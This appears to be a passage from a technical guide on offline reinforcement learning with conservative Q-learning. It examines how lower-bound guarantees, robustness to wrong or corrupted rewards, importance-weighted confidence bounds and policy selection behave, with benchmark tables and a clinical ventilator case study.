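A designer who is unsure of the reward can write down several candidates and relabel the log with each. Suppose that α is large enough for CQL's bound to hold under every candidate. For a given policy, take the lowest of the resulting estimates. If the intended reward is one of the candidates, then

$$\min_{r'}\hat V^\pi_{r'} \;\le\; \hat V^\pi_{r_{\text{int}}} \;\le\; V^\pi_{\text{int}}$$

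The minimum is at most the estimate under the intended reward, which is at or below the intended value by CQL's theorem, so the bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which candidate is right.

In the first boat example, suppose the candidate rewards are the recorded one (10 for circling, 6 for finishing) and the intended one (0 for circling, 10 for finishing). With α = 1, the policy with the highest minimum estimate across the two circles 2/7 of the time. Its minimum estimate is 6.96 and its intended value is 7.14, so the bound holds. The policy is also better than the behaviour policy, whose intended value is 5. Always finishing would have an intended value of 10, but it is worth only 6 under the recorded reward, and the learner has to account for both candidates.

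If the intended reward is missing from the set, the first inequality can fail. For example, if the designers value circling at −10, a value that neither candidate reward assigns, the same policy has an intended value of 4.29, and the estimate of 6.96 is too high.

Adding candidates makes such an omission less likely but lowers the estimates. If the set includes a reward that is −100 for everything, no policy's estimate can exceed −100, and the minimum may be the same for good and bad policies. If the set includes every reward function, the two-designers problem returns.

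*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines the set as all reward functions with a given correlation to the recorded one, instead of listing its members. It trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function in that set. This improved the worst-case reward in five test environments. The guarantee still depends on the intended reward having the given correlation. In the first boat example the correlation is −1, so the intended reward would be outside any set defined by a positive correlation.

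The result also depends on whether the minimum is taken for each answer or for each whole policy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one candidate reward gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second, while the other does the opposite. Taking the lowest reward for each answer gives 0 for both, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) uses a case of this kind to prove that pessimism about rewards can fail to return a good response. Taking the minimum for each whole policy preserves more information. A policy that tosses a coin between the answers has a value of 0.5 under both candidates, while a policy that always gives the same answer has a worst case of 0.

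New information about the goal can also be used to correct the recorded reward directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to repair an imperfect reward. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well under the true reward as a reference policy does.

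## Why do some policies trained on wrong rewards still behave well?

A policy trained on a wrong reward can behave well without any correction to the reward. Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. One dataset records moderately skilled runs of Hopper, the one-legged robot on which Kumar and colleagues checked their bound. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the recorded behaviour scores 44. The policy CQL trained on the true reward scored 85, and the one it trained on the negated reward scored 89. The negated reward penalises staying upright and moving forward, yet the robot trained on it stayed upright for an average of 962 of 1,000 steps.

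### A grid world with lava

Li and colleagues explain such results with a small grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key and should avoid lava. The log holds 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Recording stopped when the agent touched the lava. An agent that reached the key could stay there, and recording continued until the 20 steps were up.

They trained pessimistic value iteration, described earlier, on this log. Their version bases its penalties on counts and gives any state without recorded actions a value below the lowest possible return. Suppose that value is −20. If all rewards are zero, the lava route is worth about −20, because it ends in a state without recorded actions, while the key route loses only the small count penalties. If the rewards are negated, touching the lava gives a reward of 1 and reaching the key gives −1, so the lava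 route is worth about −19 and the key route about −1, and the learner chooses the key in both cases.

In the experiment, the method achieved the best possible return, 0.92, whether it was trained on the true reward or any of the three wrong ones. A learner that copied the most frequent action walked into the lava and scored −1.19.

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" calls this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". It produced good behaviour here because the recording rule cut the bad episodes short. If the log had also included the agent standing in the lava until step 20, the learner could have stood in the lava and still stayed within the data.

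### The theorem

The general result describes the learner's behaviour as a constrained problem. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the data distribution never produces that state and action, and 0 if it does. The problem is

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi(s_0) \le 0$$

Here V^π is the value under the recorded reward, whether or not that reward is correct, and V_c^π is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves this problem without being given c.

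A sufficiently pessimistic method is called admissible. It performs almost as well as any policy covered by the data, under every reward function that matches the recorded reward on the data and may be very low elsewhere. One such function is r − λc, which subtracts λ for each step outside the data. A policy that does well under this function must leave the data only rarely.

In a deterministic task with 20 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty just above 40 is enough to deter a policy from leaving the data, because leaving can gain at most 40. The penalty may have to be much larger if outcomes are random. If a route gains 40 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up outside the data for one step, the penalty must be about 40,000 to make the route unattractive. The paper's formula gives 41 for any 20-step task, but its proof does not account for policies that leave the data only occasionally.

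Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data have what the authors call positive bias. Take any policy that solves the constrained problem to within an error η. The data are positively biased to degree 1/ε if every such policy satisfies

$$V_{\text{int}}(\pi^*) - V_{\text{int}}(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon + O(\eta)$$

for every recorded reward in a given set, where V_int is the intended value and π* is the best policy. A small ε means that almost any policy that stays within the data and does well under the recorded reward is also good under the intended one.

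By the theorem, an admissible method then learns a policy whose intended value is within about ε of the best, provided the data cover the best policy. The remaining error shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The paper calls offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because either a correct reward or a positive data bias is enough. But the bias is defined using the intended value, so a user cannot calculate ε from the log.

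Data from a single deterministic expert have a strong positive bias, because a learner can stay within the data only by copying the expert. Data from non-experts can also have a positive bias, as in the grid world, even with its 80 percent of failures. But if an expert occasionally takes a terrible action, that action is in the log, and a learner with a wrong reward may choose it every time.

The theorem also limits how often the policy leaves the data, which matters for safety if the data contain only safe states. To test this, the researchers deleted every unsafe transition from 16 simulated navigation datasets and trained two pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six, compared with seven for the best specialised method on each task. On the four tasks involving driving in circles, both methods exceeded the limit at least twofold.

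### CQL is not among the methods covered

The appendix lists nine methods as admissible, including ATAC and PSPI but not CQL. Li and colleagues say the list is incomplete, so CQL's absence does not prove that it fails the condition.

The grid world suggests that it can fail, at least with a table. Where the two recorded routes part, 80 percent of the records head for the lava. The state reached there has no recorded actions, so CQL never changes its initial value, as in the example of the robot in the lift. Call that value −L. With zero rewards and no discounting, a policy that heads for the lava with probability p has the two-sided estimate

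$$\hat V(p) = -Lp - \alpha\,\frac{(p-0.8)^2}{0.16}$$

If the table starts at zero, the estimate is highest at p = 0.8 for every α, so CQL copies the data, including the lava. If L = 10, the best p is 0 when α = 1 but 0.72 when α = 10. CQL penalises departures from the recorded frequencies, so a larger penalty weight can make it copy common failures more closely.

### CQL's own results

Li and colleagues tested CQL and four other methods on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark collection. The datasets cover three simulated robots: the hopper, a two-legged walker and the "half-cheetah", a running robot. Labels such as "medium" and "expert" describe the skill of the recorded behaviour, and "medium-replay" data come from a policy while it was still learning. These are some of CQL's scores:

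| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 66.0 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Walker, expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 |
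| Half-cheetah, random | −0.1 | 30.7 | – | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 48.2 | – | 34.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.3 | – | 93.9 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

CQL failed with wrong rewards on many of the hopper and walker datasets, but the wrong rewards may not be the cause. Before training with wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the transitions in which the robot falls, because otherwise falling would count as a way to stay within the data. The fourth column shows that this deletion alone ruined CQL on several datasets, even with the true reward.

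The paper suggests that training became unstable. The deletion also leaves the last state before each fall without a recorded action, so CQL neither fits nor penalises that state's Q-values. ATAC performed much better. On the medium walker data after the deletion, it scored 86.4 with the true reward and at least 72.7 with each wrong reward.

The half-cheetah results are easier to interpret because the episodes always last 1,000 steps and the researchers deleted nothing from the data. CQL reached expert level with expert data whichever reward it was trained on, but with data from random behaviour it needed the true reward to learn anything useful.

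On 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, CQL's average success rate was 48 percent with the true reward and 42 to 43 percent with the wrong ones. Copying the recorded actions succeeded 71 percent of the time, so the drop was small partly because CQL gained little from the true reward. On the door-opening task, CQL's success rate fell from 82 percent with the true reward to 12 percent or less with the wrong ones.

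These tests also used the true reward indirectly, to choose the penalty weight α. For each dataset and each reward, the researchers tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and kept the one whose policies scored best on the real task. For the half-cheetah's medium-replay data, they chose 0.1 with the true reward and 100 with each wrong one. A user who has only a wrong reward could not choose α this way.

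### What the estimates mean under a wrong reward

On the expert walker data, CQL learned almost equally good behaviour from the true, zero, random and negated rewards, but its theorem bounds a different value in each case. If the robot keeps walking and γ = 0.99, that value is 0 with zero rewards and about 50 with random rewards, which average 0.5 per step. With negated rewards, it is the negative of the value under the true reward.

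A user cannot learn how well the robot walks from a correct lower bound on any of these three numbers. With zero rewards, every policy has a recorded value of 0, whether the robot walks or falls, and negating the rewards repeats the two designers' sign error. The good behaviour comes from the data, and a user would find no evidence of it in CQL's estimates alone.

### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

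Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already noticed that performance on some benchmarks hardly depends on the reward used in training. They wanted datasets for comparing methods that learn rewards from human preferences, so they tested training with every reward set to zero or to the dataset's average. On 7 of 17 datasets, the better of CQL's two results with these uninformative rewards matched or exceeded its result with the true reward.

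Some of these cases show a weakness of CQL rather than an easy dataset. On expert half-cheetah data, CQL's return was 258 when trained with the true reward and 3,547 when trained with all rewards set to zero. BEAR, an earlier offline method, reached 11,329 with the true reward.

Shin and colleagues give two reasons why uninformative rewards can work. Many offline methods stay close to the recorded actions, which is enough to behave well when an expert chose them. A constant reward can also guide learning, because the total depends on how long a run lasts. If every step earns 1 and γ = 0.99, a robot that falls after 100 steps earns a discounted total of about 63, and one that lasts 1,000 steps earns about 100. A constant positive reward therefore favours staying upright, and a constant negative one favours falling early.

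CQL's results on the hopper's medium-replay data fit this explanation. Its return was 2,484 with the true reward, 1,970 with the average reward and 564 with zeros. Half-cheetah episodes never end early, so every behaviour earns the same total under a constant reward. On the half-cheetah's medium-replay data, CQL's return fell from 5,603 with the true reward to 1,145 with the average reward and −512 with zeros, which is below the −286 of random behaviour.

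Li and colleagues found a much smaller loss on the half-cheetah medium-replay data. The penalty weight may explain part of the difference, since they set it to 100 with wrong rewards, whereas Shin and colleagues set it to 5.

The training method also matters. Advantage-weighted regression imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with better outcomes. With the average reward on the same data, it kept 95 percent of its return, while CQL kept 20 percent.

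### Training on wrong rewards as a diagnostic

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check on benchmark results. If a method scores 90 with the true reward and 88 with zeros, the 90 is weak evidence that it can maximise reward. They also turn the check into an estimate of the data's positive bias:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\; 0\}}$$

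J* is the best achievable score, and J_worst is the lowest true score among the policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100, the estimate is 2 when J_worst is 50 and infinite when J_worst is 100 or more.

The estimated bias depends on the method as well as the data. On the expert hopper data, ATAC scored at least 110.7 with every wrong reward, which gives an infinite bias. CQL's worst score was 0.7, which gives a bias of about 1, the value for a dataset that doesn't help. Calculating either estimate requires knowing the intended reward and running the policies to score them on it.

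### When only some rewards are wrong

Corrupting some rewards can do more damage than replacing all of them. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted 30 percent of the transitions in medium-replay data and tested the learned policies in the uncorrupted environment. The table shows CQL's scores when they added random noise to the rewards in those transitions or negated them. The scores in the first column, for correct rewards, come from separate training runs by Li and colleagues, so the comparison is only approximate.

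| Robot | Correct rewards | Noise in 30 percent | 30 percent negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 48.2 | 32.6 | −1.7 |
| Walker | 74.1 | 69.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper | 79.7 | 70.8 | 49.6 |

The half-cheetah's collapse is surprising because negating a random 30 percent of rewards does not change which policy is best. With enough records of each state and action, the average recorded reward would be 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, which gives the same ranking of policies as r. In a continuous task, however, exact states rarely repeat, so a network has to average over similar ones.

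The other four offline methods that Yang and colleagues compared with their own all scored at least 40 on the same corrupted data. The data therefore still contained enough information to learn from, but CQL failed to use it.

When Li and colleagues negated every reward in the half-cheetah's medium-replay data, CQL scored 32.4, much more than the −1.7 it scored when they negated 30 percent of the rewards. Their choice of α = 100 is a likely reason, since it kept the policy close to recorded behaviour that scores 27.

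The survival theorem covers both partly corrupted and completely wrong rewards, but it is consistent with these failures because it requires an admissible method and positively biased data. CQL has not been proven admissible, and medium-replay data contain many kinds of behaviour, so a policy can stay within the data and still perform badly. For the same reason, Li and colleagues warn that more varied data can hurt when the reward is poor, although varied data usually help when the reward is right.

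### When the data favour the wrong behaviour

Data can also be biased against what the user wants. Suppose the delivery robot's recorder switches off whenever the robot hands over a parcel, and the log doesn't mark the run as finished. A method that assigns a value of −20 to states without recorded actions would then assign −20 to the state after delivery. Even with a correct reward of 10, delivering a parcel would be worth −10, which is less than the value of 0 for driving around forever.

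Li and colleagues warn that in such cases even the right reward would not lead to the right behaviour. They add that offline methods can learn gender or racial biases from the recorded decisions, and that relabelling the data with a different reward would not easily remove those biases.

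## How can a user test whether the bound holds in an application?

A 95 percent lower confidence bound fails in at most 5 percent of datasets if its stated assumptions hold. CQL's estimate comes with no such failure rate. CQL's theorem requires α to exceed a threshold that contains the unknown constant C, and users usually choose α by how well the resulting policy performs. Kumar and colleagues write that CQL's evaluation step can also be used alone to estimate a policy's value, but a user can't tell from the result how likely the estimate is to be too high.

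*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compares the estimate with the logged returns, but this doesn't show whether the bound holds, because those returns come from the behaviour policy and the bound is on the learned policy's value. If logged runs earn 5 on average and the learned policy would earn 3, an estimate of 4 is below the logged average but still violates the bound.

### Reweighting logged episodes

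Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower confidence bound without using CQL's Q-values. They take episodes from the log and multiply each episode's return R by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at every step:

$$X = R\,\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

An episode counts double if the learned policy would produce it twice as often as the behaviour policy. In the delivery robot's log, 90 percent of runs take the corridor and earn 10, and 10 percent take the ramp and earn 2. For the coin-toss policy, a corridor run has a weight of 0.5/0.9 and a ramp run has a weight of 0.5/0.1. The weighted average is 5 + 1 = 6, which is the policy's true value.

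The next step subtracts a margin for chance. Rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let b be the largest possible weighted return. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V^\pi \;\ge\; \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 episodes, weights of at most 10 and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 10 × 0.0387, or about 0.39. An average of 0.70 therefore supports a lower bound of 0.31. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 60,000 episodes.

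A user can compare this bound with CQL's estimate for the same starting states, on the same scale. If CQL's estimate is 0.25, the user can be 95 percent confident that the estimate is below the true value. If the estimate is 0.50, the test is inconclusive. The user also can't use these episodes to show that CQL overestimates the value, because the matching upper limit of 1.09 is above the highest possible return.

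Long episodes make the margin much larger because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about a million. In a simulated driving task with 20 steps, Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 episodes. The average weighted return was 0.191, but the largest possible weighted return was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, even though the true value cannot be negative.

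Their remedy is to cap each weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With v as the variance of the capped returns, the bound is

$$V^\pi \;\ge\; \bar X_c - \sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

On the same driving data this gives 0.154. The user must choose the cap c without looking at the episodes used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside 5% of the data for that choice. In the example with 1,000 episodes, a cap of 10 and a variance of 1 would reduce the margin from 0.39 to 0.17.

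*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 version that smooths the weights logarithmically and whose bounds stay valid when a user picks the best of several policies. Without such a method, a user who tests 20 policies has to divide the permitted failure probability by 20, which raises the Hoeffding margin in the example from 0.39 to 0.55. Another version, *PERRY* (2025), uses auxiliary data to construct confidence intervals.

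### What the reweighted bound assumes

The user must know the behaviour policy's probabilities. A company that logs its own software's decisions can record the probabilities too, but a hospital has to estimate them from what clinicians did. If an action's true probability is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.45, its ratio is 11 percent too large. The same error at each of 20 steps makes the episode's weight about eight times too large.

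Hidden causes of the recorded actions can also make the bound fail. In the earlier crowded corridor example, the reweighted average for a policy that always takes the corridor is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10, although the true value is 0. CQL makes the same error, so agreement between the two methods would not show that the bound holds.

Coverage affects the bound's usefulness more than its validity. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that evaluating a policy requires data only along that policy's own path. If the log lacks some of the actions on that path, Thomas and colleagues show that the bound still holds, because the missing episodes count as zero, the lowest rescaled return. Suppose the log contains only corridor runs that earn 10, and the coin-toss policy would also take a ramp that earns −50. If returns are rescaled so that −50 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the average weighted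 return is 0.5, which converts back to the correct value of −20. Without the rescaling, the average would be 5. The user has to know the lowest possible return to rescale this way.

The episodes must be independent of each other and must not have influenced the choice of policy, and the environment must stay the same. This bound, like CQL's, covers only value under the recorded reward.

### What a limited trial adds

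When the learned policy runs in the real environment, every importance weight is 1, so ten episodes give the same Hoeffding margin as 1,000 logged episodes with weights of up to 10. With 100 episodes, the margin falls to 0.12. The user also doesn't need to know the behaviour policy, and the results reflect any changes in the environment since the data was recorded.

A trial adds less when the log is already large and the policies are similar. Thomas and colleagues tested a policy for choosing advertisements in a simulator built from a company's website data. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. Two million logged episodes gave a 95 percent lower bound of 0.077, and five million gave 0.0803. Another million episodes under the new policy raised the bound to 0.081. (The paper prints 0.81, which must be a misprint.)

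A small trial, like a short log, can miss rare disasters. After 100 episodes without one, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is still almost 3 percent. The trial also exposes people to a policy that can perform arbitrarily poorly in the real environment (*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The method in that paper divides a small number of trials between comparing policies and improving them. A confidence bound calculated before a policy is changed doesn't cover the new version.

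### Choosing among policies offline

Users usually train several policies with different settings, including different values of α, and then must choose one. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten algorithms, including CQL, using 162,864 policies trained on 114 datasets, and finds that tuning often changes which algorithm looks best.

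*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bus control, notes that researchers commonly make this choice by running the policies in the "real environment". It instead tries the average learned Q-value as an offline score. That score is unsuitable for choosing CQL's α. With exact averages, a smaller α gives higher estimates, so the score would favour the policy with the least protection against overestimation.

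Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is a common alternative. It repeats the Bellman update for a fixed policy without CQL's penalty, then averages the estimated values at the start of an episode. Omi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,560 policies in which FQE could often rank the policies without new trials. The ranking can be correct even if the values are wrong, since adding 50 to every estimate wouldn't change the order.

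Checking a fitted Q-function on held-out data is harder than it looks. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that the obvious score, the squared difference between a Q-value and its one-step target, mixes two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q-\mathcal{B}^\pi Q)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\,|\,s,a)\big]$$

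Here y is the target calculated from one recorded transition, and 𝓑^πQ is its true average. Only the first term on the right measures the error in Q. The second measures randomness in the targets, and it is smaller for Q-functions that understate how much outcomes differ.

Suppose an action earns no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20, with no discounting. The correct Q-function values the action at 10, which differs from each sampled target by 10, and it values the next states exactly. A wrong Q-function that also values the action at 10, but values the two states at 5 and 15, is off by 5 at both steps. If half the records come from each step, the mean squared error against the targets is 50 for the correct function and 25 for the wrong one.

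Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each one-step error by the difference between the candidate and a rival, so that random outcomes cancel on average. Before their method adds a further penalty, the correct function scores 0 in this example and the wrong one scores 12.5. Their guarantee compares the selected candidate with the best one available. If every candidate is at least 50 too high, selection cannot produce a lower bound.

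### DeepVent: a clinical case

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepVent, which was trained on hospital records using CQL to recommend settings for mechanical ventilators, which help intensive-care patients breathe. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, DeepVent chooses one of seven ranges for each of three settings: the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen in it, and the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out.

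At the end of an episode, the reward is +1 if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 otherwise. Before that, each step's reward is the change in a modified Apache II score, which measures the severity of illness, divided by the score's range:

$$r_t = \frac{A_{t+1}-A_t}{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}$$

Kondrup and colleagues removed the oxygen and breathing-rate items from the Apache II score so that their reward wouldn't favour "normal" values that may be wrong for a particular patient. But they state in *Deep Conservative Reinforcement Learning for Personalization of Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* that a higher score means a sicker patient, so the reward formula as printed rewards deterioration. The 2023 conference version repeats the formula. The formula may be misprinted and the software correct, but CQL's theorem would hold whichever sign the reward had.

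Checking the discount factor is just as important. Kondrup and colleagues chose γ = 0.75 by grid search. In an episode that lasts all 18 steps, this reduces the final reward to 0.0075 at the start, so the difference between survival and death is worth 0.015. A change of 3 percent of the severity score's range in the first four hours is worth 0.03, twice as much.

The DeepVent paper evaluated the system using FQE with only the survival reward. DeepVent scored 0.743, compared with 0.502 for the physicians' recorded returns. The paper also reported that DeepVent's average starting value stayed below 1, the highest possible return, even for patients with unusual measurements, while the average for a system trained without CQL's penalty exceeded 1. From these starting values and DeepVent's choice of settings in common clinical ranges, the paper concluded that DeepVent was "highly reliable" and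 made safe recommendations.

The test against 1 detects only impossible estimates, so a policy with a true value of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.74 would pass. The values also came from FQE, with a different reward from the one used in training, so the test didn't check CQL's own lower bound. Kondrup and colleagues chose α = 0.1 by grid search and didn't compare it with the theoretical threshold. They also didn't test whether unrecorded factors had influenced the physicians. They acknowledge that FQE gives only an estimate and that a clinical or simulated evaluation would be more reliable.

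Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared DeepVent with clinicians, with BCQ (an offline method that restricts actions to those resembling the data) and with T-CQL, their own extension of CQL. They used both FQE and 98 "digital twins", which are simulated patients calibrated on hospital data. The last column shows how often each policy kept blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure within safe limits.

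| Policy | FQE score | Safety limits met |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

DeepVent scored well above the clinicians on FQE but met the safety limits less often. Yu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the limitations of offline evaluation. The reward may also explain part of it, because FQE estimated expected return and the reward did not directly include these limits. Inaccuracies in the simulated patients are another possible cause.

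In *IntelliLung*, another ventilation project, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) checked coverage more closely. They found that the overall distribution of breath volumes looked similar for clinicians and a trained policy, but the mismatch was large when they took each patient's state and the other settings into account. Of their three trained policies, the one with the highest FQE score was also the furthest from the data, where FQE is least trustworthy. They therefore kept the 10% of each algorithm's saved policies that were closest to the data and chose the one with the highest FQE score. They still call for prospective studies and randomised trials.

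IntelliLung's *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* also describes a "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside existing systems. A shadow deployment can reveal faulty inputs and strange recommendations without changing treatment, but it doesn't show what would have happened if clinicians had followed the software's advice.

### Checking the recorded reward

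Confidence bounds and FQE assume the reward is correct. Training on deliberately wrong rewards, the diagnostic described earlier, tests how much the reward influences behaviour, not whether the reward is correct. Checking whether it is correct requires information from outside the log.

One check is to have the people affected by the reward review its definition. For a ventilator, they include patients, families and nurses as well as doctors. Without reading the code, they can compare pairs of invented cases, such as a patient who improves and one who deteriorates, and say which should score higher. In DeepVent's case, comparing their answers with the computed scores would expose a reversed sign or a discount factor that makes survival almost irrelevant.

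Yousuf and colleagues worked with clinicians to define a reward from days without a ventilator and time within safe physiological ranges. When they trained CQL on mortality alone, the correlation between its Q-values and time within safe ranges was −0.04, so the Q-values were almost useless for identifying patients whose measurements stayed safe. With their own reward, the correlation was 0.37.

A user can apply the same idea to outcomes that the reward omits, such as later disability or distress. Reviewers score a sample of complete episodes without seeing the recorded rewards, and the user looks for episodes where the scores conflict with the rewards. The sample should include episodes that the learned policy makes more likely, since reward errors tend to be larger in those episodes, as in the boat race.

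The reviewers' scores can also replace the recorded return in the confidence bound. With 100 logged episodes and weights of up to 10, the Hoeffding margin is 1.22, which is more than the whole range of scores. Such a sample can expose errors but can't support a useful bound. With 100 episodes from a trial of the learned policy, the margin is 0.12, so an average score of 0.70 supports a lower bound of 0.58 on the policy's value as the reviewers judge it.
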